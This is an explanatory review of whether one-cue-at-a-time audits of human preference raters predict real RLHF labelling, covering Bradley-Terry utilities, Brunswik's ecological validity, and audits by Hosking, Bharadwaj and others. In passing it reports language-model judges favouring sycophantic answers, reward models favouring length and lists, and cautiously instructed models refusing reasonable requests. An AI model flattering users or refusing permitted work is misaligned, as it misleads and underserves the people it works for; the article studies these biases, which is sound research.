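# Do one-cue-at-a-time experiments on preference annotators predict real preference labelling?

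## What is a single-factor audit, and what would make it ecologically valid?

A language model, the program behind an AI chatbot, gets most of its abilities by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it so that its answers suit its users, partly by showing people two answers to the same question, asking which is better, and training the model towards the kind of answer people pick. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

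Since these judgements shape the finished model, researchers want to know what drives them. People may pick an answer because it is correct, but also because it is longer, is formatted as a tidy list, or sounds confident. A cue is a feature that may sway the choice in this way. A single-factor audit is an experiment that changes one cue in a response, tries to keep the rest fixed, and measures how people's choices change. In real preference collection, the two answers usually differ in many respects at once, and the judges and their instructions are not the same as in the audit. An audit's result may or may not hold in that setting. If it does, the audit is usually said to have ecological validity.

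### From choices to a reward model

RLHF starts with preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction), and a rater chooses the better one. Some raters are crowdworkers who earn a small fee per task; others are specialists or ordinary users of a chatbot. Developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, then tune the language model so that its responses receive high scores from the reward model (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It substitutes for the raters, who could never judge all the responses that a language model produces during training.

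To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(u(A) − u(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater chooses A. The terms u(A) and u(B) are utilities, the underlying quality of each response. We can't observe utilities directly, so we infer them from raters' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward model's score serves as u. For each preference pair, training computes the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice and adjusts the reward model to raise it.

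Solving the formula for the difference in utility gives u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. This difference is measured in logits. Two responses of equal utility split the raters evenly, a lead of one logit gives the better response 73 percent of choices, and a lead of two gives it 88 percent. Only differences in utility affect these probabilities, so adding five to every utility changes none of them. The probability curve is steepest in the middle, so the same change in logits shifts more choices when two responses are nearly tied than when one is far ahead.

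The formula gives each response one utility, whoever is judging. Ghafouri and colleagues question RLHF's more basic assumptions that each person has a preference about the responses and that the rating task captures it. They find this plausible where one response is clearly better, but doubt it for value-laden or ambiguous cases. "Helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Also, not all preference labels now come from people alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models that labelled pairs under human guidance reached higher agreement than either people or language models working alone. An audit of human raters covers only part of the labelling in such a data set.

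### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether confident wording sways raters. The prompt is "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" The base response is "Leaves probably turn yellow because their chlorophyll breaks down and other pigments show through." The researcher creates the edited response by changing only "probably" to "certainly". Ten raters see the two versions side by side, in random left-right order, and each picks the better answer. Six pick the edited version.

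Annotators chose the confident version 60 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if the wording made no difference. On the utility scale, the estimated effect is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 logits in favour of the confident version. If the same effect applied to a pair in which the confident response was otherwise two logits worse than its rival, it would raise that response's share from 12 percent to 17 percent.

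Six out of ten is weak evidence, because ten tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 38 percent of the time. Auditors therefore repeat the comparison with many prompts, which also keeps the result from depending on one sentence about leaves. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave human raters 100 pairs for each of five cues, with three raters per pair and the label decided by majority vote. A language model first rewrote a response to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the result to remove the cue. The second rewrite served as the base response because any rewriting by a language model leaves other traces, and comparing a rewritten response with an untouched one would mix those traces with the cue.

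It would be easier to check whether confident responses win more often in existing preference data, but the result would be hard to interpret. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had separate groups of crowdworkers score the quality and the assertiveness of the same responses, and found a correlation of 0.68 between the two scores. They could not tell whether assertive responses were better or whether good responses seemed more assertive. A model might also write both more confidently and more accurately on subjects it handles well, in which case raters might be rewarding accuracy and ignoring tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise say they use edits because a simple correlation can conflate several features. In the leaf example, the researcher sets the tone, and what the response says about chlorophyll is the same in both versions.

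That control also separates confident wording from the accuracy or detail that may accompany it in ordinary responses. The result measures the effect of the wording alone, which may not match the difference between confident and hesitant responses as raters normally see them. Psychologists were debating this problem long before chatbots existed.

### Brunswik's two ideas

The term "ecological validity" comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it more narrowly than most people do now. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) examines how people judge things they cannot sense directly, such as an object's distance, from cues that are only roughly reliable. Brunswik defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation, in a person's surroundings, with the thing it indicates. In preliminary figures he cited from magazine photographs,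 an object's height in the picture correlated with its real distance at about 0.6, and its brightness at only about 0.2.

*The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* distinguishes a cue's ecological validity from how far people rely on it, using the example of an observer who guesses a stranger's age. The cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the stranger's true age, and cue utilization is its correlation with the observer's guess. For AI responses, the ecological validity of confident wording in this first sense would be its correlation with, say, accuracy. An audit instead measures how much the wording affects the rater's judgement. A preference for confident responses is therefore not automatically an error. If confident responses in a given data set are more often right, the cue deserves some weight, but an audit alone cannot show how much.

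Brunswik's second idea, which he called representative design, was about how to design experiments. The classical rule was to vary one condition and hold all others constant. Brunswik objected that this breaks up relations that exist outside the laboratory. In one of his own studies, people judged soldiers' personalities from photographs in which all the soldiers wore the same clothing and took the same posture. This removed a possible influence on the judges, but it also removed any natural correlation between dress, posture and personality. He proposed sampling situations as pollsters sample people, and letting the cues in them vary together as they normally do.

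Brunswik tried it on the perception of size. An assistant stopped a student at random moments in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Over 93 such situations, her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Brunswik also used the records to check two laboratory findings. The records supported Weber's law, which holds that errors in judging a length grow in proportion to the length. But they showed no sign of a textbook illusion in which people overestimate vertical lines compared with horizontal ones, which laboratory drawings had produced quite consistently. The student's estimates leaned slightly the other way, though this evidence was weak because it came from only 25 vertical extents and 57 horizontal ones.

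A similar worry applies to single-factor audits. An effect may be repeatable with one kind of constructed material but absent from the material people ordinarily judge, or it may hold in both, as Weber's law does.

Brunswik thought one-variable experiments could show that something happens "at least under certain conditions", and he granted that this is often all a researcher needs. He thought they were weakest at estimating how much competing factors contribute relative to one another, because the answer depends on which levels of each factor the experimenter chose and how often each level occurs in the conditions of interest. By that standard, an audit may well establish that confident wording can sway raters, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that confident wording outweighs length or accuracy in a particular company's data.

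In a short essay, *Representative Design* (1998), Hammond, a psychologist who took up Brunswik's programme, reduces the principle to the rule that researchers should generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. He complained that psychologists kept a double standard. They would recruit several hundred participants so that they could safely generalise over people, then have them all judge a single stranger and draw conclusions about judgements of strangers in general. An audit with 300 raters but only one question, about leaves, would make the same mistake.

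By Hammond's account, experimenters had two replies. The first was that sampling situations is impossible, or at least difficult. Brunswik admitted that his size study had taken an almost inordinate amount of work. This reply is much weaker for audits, because logs of real prompts are available. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the prompts for three of their cues from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, although they kept only well-formed, single-sentence English questions, which are a narrow slice of what users type. The second reply was that experimenters did not want to generalise beyond the laboratory, only to test a hypothesis properly. Hammond saw no answer to this. It is a fair defence of an audit meant to show that a bias can exist, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the result to correct a real data set.

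### The looser modern sense

Most researchers now apply "ecological validity" to whole experiments. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments, or generalises to them. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting the term this way. He defends both this use and the original, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment.

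Others are less forgiving of the modern usage, which Hammond regarded as a corruption that confuses the validity of cues with representative design. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, report that researchers seldom define the term, yet often use it to dismiss one another's experiments. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, looked at 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. In 37 percent the term appeared nowhere else, and another 31 percent used it without defining it. They would drop the term because it confuses the realism of a method with the validity of its results, which encourages the belief that a realistic method guarantees valid results.

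The encyclopedia entry points out that a change of meaning is not a fault in itself. A more serious criticism is that "the real world" does not specify a particular setting. Holleman and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly which context they want to learn about, and researchers can do this for preference audits. The context is a data collection with particular prompts, response pairs, raters and instructions. From here on, ecological validity means the degree to which an audit's materials, raters and task resemble real preference collection closely enough for its result to hold there. The target distribution is the mix of prompts and response pairs in the collection that the audit should inform.

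In this sense, naturalness in general does not matter. Comparing two texts in a web form is thoroughly artificial, but crowdworkers produce much real preference data this way. An audit can thus look very lifelike and still differ from its target in ways that matter, above all in the pairs of texts being compared. The warning from Pinson and colleagues also applies: resemblance is a reason to expect a result to carry over, but only a comparison with real preference data can show that it does.

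Ecological validity differs from both internal and external validity. Internal validity is the extent to which an audit shows that the cue, rather than some flaw in the experiment, produced the difference in choices. External validity is the extent to which results from one context generalise to any other, including other languages, later chatbots or other kinds of reader. Ecological validity, as defined here, is the part of external validity that concerns real preference collection. The leaf experiment might have excellent internal validity and still mislead us about a data set in which hardly any two responses are so alike. A log of real preference labels is realistic, but nobody varied the tone while holding the rest fixed, so we can't tell from the log alone what effect the tone had.

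### How an audit can fail to transfer

An edit may change more than the intended cue. Replacing "probably" with "certainly" makes the tone more confident, but it also strengthens the claim, and raters may be reacting to the claim. When two responses differ by only one word, raters may notice the edit and give that word more attention than they would in an ordinary pair. The edit may also create an unusual combination of cues, such as great confidence in an answer with plainly thin content. The audit's raters may differ from the people who label the real data in expertise, culture or fatigue, all of which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the influences on preference labels. The task may differ too. Bharadwaj and colleagues told most of their raters to attend closely to content and formatting and to justify each choice in detail, which a rater with a long queue of pairs and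 no such instruction may never do.

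## What have audits of human raters found, and did their edits change only one thing?

Hosking and colleagues had language models write whole responses in different tones, while Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite finished responses. Both audits found that style sways human raters' judgements, but the versions they compared differed in more than the style the researchers meant to vary.

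### Assertive answers and missed errors

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues used five chat models: two sizes of Cohere's Command, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and Meta's Llama 2 13B. Developers have since replaced all of them, so the error rates below describe old models, though readers' ability to spot errors has presumably changed less.

The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some responses, they also received an instruction that the raters never saw. Under one instruction, the model had to give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if it did not know the topic. Under the opposite instruction, it had to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Another pair of instructions varied complexity, with one calling for short words suitable for a child and the other for an expert's technical terms. A baseline condition had no such instruction.

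This produced 1,500 responses, for which the researchers collected 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. The raters were native English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. One group scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each response was. Because the groups were separate, the people scoring quality had not looked for errors beforehand, a task that turned out to affect scores.

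An instruction to sound assertive might change how many errors a response contains as well as how many a reader notices. The researchers therefore checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error. These are the percentages of responses, excluding refusals, that had a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3 | 20.3 |
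| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in nearly every condition, even though their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They did worst on assertive responses, where they marked errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate; the gap was much smaller for cautious responses. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious responses than in baseline ones, but the crowdworkers found more. When responses misrepresented their source text, the gap between the two groups was also larger for assertive responses (16.7 percentage points) than for cautious ones (6.0).

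The researchers' own counts are the weak point because they cover only 300 responses. If the researchers divided these evenly among the five conditions, each percentage is based on about 60 responses, and the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent is fewer than ten responses. They also acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' rates are based on far more responses, and another result supports the main finding. The more assertive a response seemed to the third group, the fewer errors the second group marked in it, whether or not there had been a hidden instruction.

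These findings concern perceived accuracy rather than preference. Raters saw two responses at a time, but these came from different models and each got its own score, so nobody chose between an assertive and a cautious version of the same answer. Quality scores rose slightly with the assertive and complex instructions, and cautious responses scored lowest. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at a given level of quality, which hints that training on preferences makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

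In one published example, a request for a sloe gin recipe, the hidden instructions changed the content of the answer as well as its tone. Command 52B's default recipe steeped 500 grams of sloes in a jar with sugar and spices. When told to be assertive, the model gave a recipe with half a cup of sloes, no spices and ten minutes of simmering in water. When told to be cautious, it produced a disclaimer that it knew little about sloe gin, followed by instructions for ordinary gin. A rater who preferred one of these answers might have preferred its recipe rather than its tone.

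The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 percent to 24 percent. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 900 responses, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores more than any other error. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their error comparisons because raters found them hard to interpret, and they report that including them would not have changed the conclusions much. Even without refusals, cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Raters also judged simple responses to be less assertive and cautious responses to be less complex, so the two cues moved together.

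This audit therefore held too little fixed to count as a single-factor audit. It measured the whole effect of telling a model to sound assertive, including everything else the instruction changed, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the tone. The whole effect may even be more useful to a developer who is about to write such an instruction.

### Five cues, 100 pairs each

Bharadwaj and colleagues presented the later audit at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and it came closer to the ideal. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a response to each prompt, then rewrote it to strengthen one of five cues: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or echoing their views) and vagueness. The prompts differed by cue. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art isn't "just lazy". For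 vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where readers need detail, so preferring vague answers would clearly be a fault.

For the first four cues, the raters were Prolific workers in the United States and Britain who had passed the platform's test for AI-related tasks. Each study had 300 raters, who each judged at most three pairs and could pick either response or call a tie. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs themselves, following the same procedure. That result needs to be read with caution, because people who have designed a test for a bias are hardly typical raters.

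The researchers then gave the same kinds of pairs to four reward models and to three general-purpose language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how often people and reward models favoured the version with more of the cue.

| Cue | Human majority | Reward models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
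| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly below the human rate |
| Vagueness | far below the models | about 61% |

People strongly favoured structured responses, disliked jargon, and leaned towards the shorter version. They were evenly divided on sycophancy, whereas the language-model judges chose the sycophantic response 75 to 85 percent of the time. At least on these pairs, it was the models that preferred long and jargon-heavy text, a preference often attributed to human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at ordinary training data, where structure and jargon were related to the labels differently than in the edited pairs.

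The human percentages count majority votes, and they seem to leave out pairs where the vote was tied or all three raters disagreed. For length, 89 of the 100 pairs remained after that filter, and 33.7 percent corresponds to 30 of those 89. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the result shows that raters leaned towards shorter responses but not by how much.

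Majority voting also exaggerates effects. Suppose that, for every pair, 80 percent of individual raters prefer the structured version. The majority of three will then prefer it about 90 percent of the time, because two of the three raters rarely dissent on the same pair. On the utility scale, treating the majority rate as the individual rate would turn an effect of 1.4 logits into one of more than 2. Individual votes are therefore a better starting point for applying these results to a data set with one label per pair.

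Agreement among the raters was lower than the majority figures suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two-thirds, so three people tossing coins would average 75 percent. The raters averaged 80.7 percent for structure and 77.3 percent for jargon, but only 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for sycophancy. They could also call a tie, which lowers the score, so the comparison with coins is a little harsh. Even so, they clearly disagreed about most of the length and sycophancy pairs. An even split on sycophancy could mean that nobody cared about it, or that some raters liked it and others did not.

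People and models can also disagree on individual pairs even when their averages are similar. Reward models favoured sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 percent of pairs. For structure, where the averages were also similar, they disagreed on 12.6 percent.

### What the edits changed besides the cue

An off-target change is any difference an edit introduces besides the cue it was meant to change. Bharadwaj and colleagues print a sample pair for each cue, all answering a question about the benefits of exercise. Some of the pairs differ in several ways.

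In the length example, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. It also says that people "may experience" the benefits, while the short version states them without hedging. The longer text is therefore more informative, more technical and less confident. In the sycophancy example, the edit adds some flattery but also removes the remark that research supports the claim. The structure example comes much closer to changing only one thing, because it turns a sentence listing three benefits into a numbered list and keeps almost all the wording.

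A more serious problem appears in a longer example for vagueness, where the specific answer is written in paragraphs and the vague one is mostly a bulleted list with headings. The human judges preferred the specific answer and the reward models preferred the vague one. But when researchers deliberately varied structure, reward models chose the structured text nine times in ten. If other vague versions were also lists, the models' apparent preference for vagueness may partly be a preference for lists.

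GPT-4o's instructions explain some of this. For length, it had to make the response longer "but change *nothing* else", which is impossible to do literally because the extra words either add facts, which changes the content, or pad the response, which readers may dislike for its own sake. For jargon, it had to write one version for a technically proficient audience and another for non-experts, so raters compared two extremes. A response with one or two unexplained terms might lose far fewer votes than the 20.9 percent figure implies.

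The instruction printed for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, since raters would have had little reason to favour one version so heavily if both had kept their lists. Still, it means readers cannot check how the researchers produced the plain versions.

These examples involve two kinds of unintended change. Some are accidents of the rewriting, such as a corrected typo or a phrase GPT-4o tends to use. Others come with the cue itself, as when a longer response also contains more content. The remedy that Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted works on the accidents.

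### Rewriting twice

The remedy is to use the second rewrite, instead of the original, as the base response. It comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a study of which features of a response reward models score more highly.

Suppose that the original response in the leaf example, y, is hesitant and contains a typo. Suppose also that confident wording raises a response's score with raters by 0.4 logits and that a typo lowers it by 1 logit. In Re(y, 1), the rewrite meant to make y confident, the rewriting model changes "probably" to "certainly" but also corrects the typo. Re(y, 1) therefore scores 1.4 logits higher than y, and 1 logit of that difference comes from correcting the typo.

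RATE adds a second rewrite, in which the model makes the confident version hesitant again. The result, Re(Re(y, 1), 0), has the original's tone but no typo. RATE compares Re(y, 1) with this version instead of the original y. Both are free of typos, and the difference is 0.4 logits. If the original is already confident, the model first removes the cue and then restores it.

Adding a cue and removing one may have effects of different sizes. Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately and can then combine them into an average for the whole data set. Bharadwaj and colleagues strengthened the cue first, so their figures measure the effect of adding a cue to a GPT-4o response.

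Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. One is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The model may correct typos always or only sometimes, but it must do so equally often whether it is making a text more confident or less. The other assumption is that these changes simply add to the score, without altering what the cue is worth. In symbols, the score of a response is g(w, z) + h(e), where w is the cue, z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and e is whatever rewriting may disturb. The difference between the two rewrites is then:

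g(1, z) − g(0, z) + h(e₁) − h(e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the accidental features of the first and second rewrites. Under the first assumption they come from the same distribution, so h(e₁) and h(e₂) are equal on average and cancel, leaving the effect of the cue. The second assumption lets us split the score into g and h.

To test RATE, the researchers used a cue whose true effect should be zero: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, but also corrected the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. That single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole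 data set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

This is good evidence that the method cancels errors of the kind it was designed for, but the test is a favourable one because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting. It makes some other changes in only one direction, and the paper's randomly chosen samples include a few. In one sample, about length, the original states that aluminium foil "will definitely" keep things cool in the sun. The longer version keeps those words, but when GPT-4o shortened that version, it wrote that foil "can" do so. RATE compares these two rewrites, so in this sample they differ in confidence as well as length.

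In another sample, on sentiment, the original text lists what a criminal justice degree is able to do. GPT-4o made the text negative by writing "unable", then reversed the claim to make it positive again. The reward model's score fell from about 0.107 to 0.039, then recovered to 0.109. The double rewrite cannot separate the effect of the negative tone from that of the changed claim, because each rewrite changed both. Length has the same problem, because making a response longer adds facts and making it shorter removes them.

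Reber and colleagues prove that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate under some conditions, but they do not claim that rewriting always meets those conditions. They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until the results look right, and they accept that this judgement is subjective.

### From reward models to people

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on reward models and a sentiment classifier. Bharadwaj and colleagues then showed the resulting pairs to people, which raises the question of whether the method still works with human raters.

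RATE averages the differences between a reward model's scores, though Reber and colleagues note that their results extend to a function that compares two responses directly. But raters supply choices, and errors that average out in scores do not quite average out in choices. Suppose confident wording adds 1 logit, so the confident version should win 73 percent of the time. Suppose also that accidental differences favour it by 2 logits in half the pairs and count against it by 2 logits in the other half. The average difference is still 1 logit, but the confident version wins about 95 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second, or 61 percent overall. Converting that figure back into logits would give an effect less than half the true size. Only accidental changes that are the same in both versions, like the corrected typo, cancel completely.

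The additivity assumption also becomes a claim about psychology. If raters found a confident tone impressive in polished prose but faintly ridiculous in a sentence full of typos, RATE would measure only the first reaction, because it compares two polished versions. This case hardly matters for chatbot responses, which rarely contain typos. A more realistic worry is that text GPT-4o has rewritten twice has a recognisable style, and that raters weigh a cue differently in such text than in the responses they usually label. Raters may also notice the edit when they compare the two versions, whereas a reward model that scores one response at a time makes no such comparison.

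Researchers could repeat the vowel test with people quite easily. Raters would choose between two GPT-4o rewrites of the same review, one beginning with a vowel and the other with a consonant. If they favoured either kind, the rewriting must have introduced a difference that mattered to them. A result near 50 percent would suggest that accidental changes had little effect on raters' choices, but it would not show that edits to cues such as length change only one thing, because making a review longer also means adding content.

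### What readers infer from a clean edit

Even if the edit is perfect and replaces only the word "probably" with "certainly", readers may form different beliefs about things that neither version mentions. They may suppose that the writer of the confident version knows more botany or has checked the answer.

Political scientists have met the same difficulty in surveys that ask people to react to an imaginary situation. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a survey information equivalent if people who read them form the same beliefs about the background of the situation and differ only in the belief under study. Random assignment does not ensure this, because it only determines who reads which version, and the versions can still lead people to different beliefs about the background.

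In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten other features of the country, such as its wealth, religion and trade with the United States. They asked what these had been ten years earlier, so that the country's being a democracy now could not easily have caused them. If the versions had been information equivalent, the two groups would have given the same answers. In the basic version of the experiment, their answers differed on all ten features. People who had read "democracy" filled in the missing details with what tends to go with democracy in the real world, so they were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States.

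Raters of AI responses probably do something similar. When Hosking and colleagues chose their cues, they suspected that complex language might make the writer seem knowledgeable and the content therefore seem true. In one of their quality checks, irrelevance affected raters' other judgements. Raters were sometimes shown a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant didn't make the response less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge accuracy regardless of the request, but they still marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory.

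A distinction from Dafoe and colleagues helps decide whether this is a flaw in an audit or part of the effect the audit is supposed to measure. Some experiments study how people react to information as presented, for instance whether support for a programme changes when it is called "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". In these experiments, whatever people infer from the wording is part of its effect. Other experiments study the effect of one belief with all other beliefs held constant, so any extra inference spoils the result.

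A preference audit can belong to either group, depending on its purpose. If the aim is to predict labels, the audit should keep the inferences that raters draw from confident text. Raters in real data collection draw them too, and the reward model learns from their choices whatever the reason. But if the audit is supposed to show that raters like confidence for its own sake, these inferences are a serious flaw, because raters may care only about accuracy and use confidence as a sign of it.

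If raters favour confident wording because it goes with accuracy in ordinary responses, correcting the bias by penalising confidence in the reward model could make the model less accurate.

Dafoe and colleagues tried several ways of blocking unwanted inferences. Telling people to think about the situation in general terms had no effect. Stating more of the background helped, but mostly for the features stated. Similarly, if an audit told raters that both responses had passed a fact-check, some might still assume that a better expert wrote the confident one. A story that made the difference look accidental worked best. In it, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survives and the democracy continues, or he dies and the army takes over. Because the outcome depended on where the bullet struck, people could infer little from it about what kind of country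 it was, and the two groups' beliefs about the background became much more alike.

An auditor could tell raters that a coin toss had decided which response would sound confident. A sensible rater would then stop treating confidence as a sign of knowledge, and any remaining preference would be for the tone itself. But nobody tells this to the people who label real preference data, so the result would be weaker evidence about their choices than an ordinary audit. Running the audit both with and without the explanation, and comparing the results, would give a rough estimate of how much of the effect depends on what raters infer.

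Even when the inferences raters draw from a cue count as part of its effect, they may not carry over from one group of raters to another, because people interpret a confident tone based on the responses they have seen before. The Prolific workers in the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues judged at most three pairs per study. Someone who has labelled thousands of responses may have learned that a chatbot sounds just as confident when it is wrong, and may then infer nothing from "certainly".

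## Can raters tell that a response has been edited, and does it matter?

A rater in the leaf experiment could notice that the wording seems unnatural, as if a program had altered it, that the two answers look like copies with one word changed, or that the researcher is studying reactions to confidence. Any of these can happen without the others. Raters may mistake a clumsy edit for ordinary bad writing and learn nothing about the study, and they can guess its purpose at once even when the edit is flawless.

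### Why two natural texts can give an audit away

Either leaf sentence would pass for a chatbot's answer on its own, but the two share thirteen of their fourteen words. Independently written answers would almost never match so closely, so a rater who sees them side by side can infer that one was edited from the other, and the word that differs shows what the study is about. More careful editing makes the intended change stand out even more, because it removes the off-target changes, as an audit must do to be internally valid.

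Near-copies may change how raters judge even if they don't suspect an edit. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. They argue that widely different responses are hard to compare, and that raters can compare an edited paragraph more closely with its original. They also report better agreement among raters who ranked such pairs. This closer comparison is an advantage for training data, but in an audit it may lead raters to give the edited feature too much weight.

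Edits are easier to spot in some audits than in others. In the audit by Hosking and colleagues, language models wrote each version from scratch, and the two recipes for sloe gin, for example, are too different to be mistaken for copies. In the structure example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the two responses have nearly identical wording, so the edit is much easier to notice.

Raters also have to read far enough to find the difference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed preference annotators' reading through their mouse movements, and suggests that task designers encourage people to finish both responses, for instance by asking comprehension questions about the later parts. A rater who stops early won't see a one-word edit near the end of a long answer, so the edit can't reveal the audit or affect the choice.

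### How well people spot altered text

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) studied programs that replace words in a review so that a classifier misjudges whether the review is positive or negative. They surveyed 378 people, who each read five altered reviews mixed with five untouched ones, shown one at a time. Nobody saw both versions of the same review at this stage. People flagged 60.3 percent of the altered reviews as computer-altered, and 21.4 percent of the untouched ones.

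A standard measure called d-prime combines the two figures:

d′ = z(share of altered texts flagged) − z(share of untouched texts flagged)

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell the texts apart. For these reviews, d′ is about 1.05, so someone with no bias toward either answer would be correct roughly 70 percent of the time.

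The edits in an audit are probably harder to spot than these word replacements, which often made a review unclear. People relied heavily on clarity to detect them, flagging 87 percent of the altered reviews they found least clear and only 26 percent of those they found clearest. A modern language model rarely leaves a sentence unclear when it edits. The participants also knew that some reviews contained replaced words, and no review was longer than 50 words.

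Another part of the survey suggests that seeing the original changes which faults people find. When people saw only the altered text, they reported grammar errors in 53.8 percent of the reviews altered by a program called CLARE, the highest rate of the nine programs. When other altered reviews appeared next to their originals, CLARE had the lowest rate of newly introduced errors, at 16.4 percent. BERTAttack had the lowest rate in the first case and the highest in the second. The two parts used different reviews and slightly different questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a text that passes alone will also pass beside its original.

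Newer research mostly tests whether people can recognise AI writing. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Google model, Gemma 3, refine six posts from before 2020. Each of the 214 participants rated four posts for trustworthiness and transparency, and only afterwards judged whether a human had written each one without AI. They were right 49 percent of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume a human author. More detailed editing instructions made the alterations easier to detect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites earlier findings of 50 to 52 percent accuracy across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and of only about 55 percent after training.

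Accuracy can be misleading here because it depends on how readily people suspect AI. Each LinkedIn participant saw four posts, three of them altered, so calling every post human would have been right a quarter of the time and calling every post altered would have been right three quarters of the time. D-prime, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of post apart, would be zero in both cases.

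The averages also hide large differences between readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to tell magazine and newspaper articles from AI-written articles on the same topics. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than chance, though they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The five who often used them for this were very accurate. The d-prime values in the table come from the average rates.

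| Readers and texts | Altered or AI-written texts flagged | Other texts flagged | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 378 people, reviews with replaced words | 60.3% | 21.4% | 1.05 |
| 4 infrequent users, AI-written articles | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 |
| 5 frequent users, AI-written articles | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 |

Five people are too few to show how accurate frequent users are in general, particularly as Russell and colleagues recruited four of them for their similarity to someone who had already done extremely well. But the five stayed accurate over further rounds, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which had been paraphrased or disguised to sound more human.

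Experienced raters who can recognise AI writing won't necessarily be able to tell which response in a preference audit was edited, because both usually come from AI. They would need to tell a language model's first answer from a rewritten one, and none of these studies measured that skill. Russell and colleagues came closest with the paraphrased articles, but their readers compared those with human writing, not with unparaphrased AI articles.

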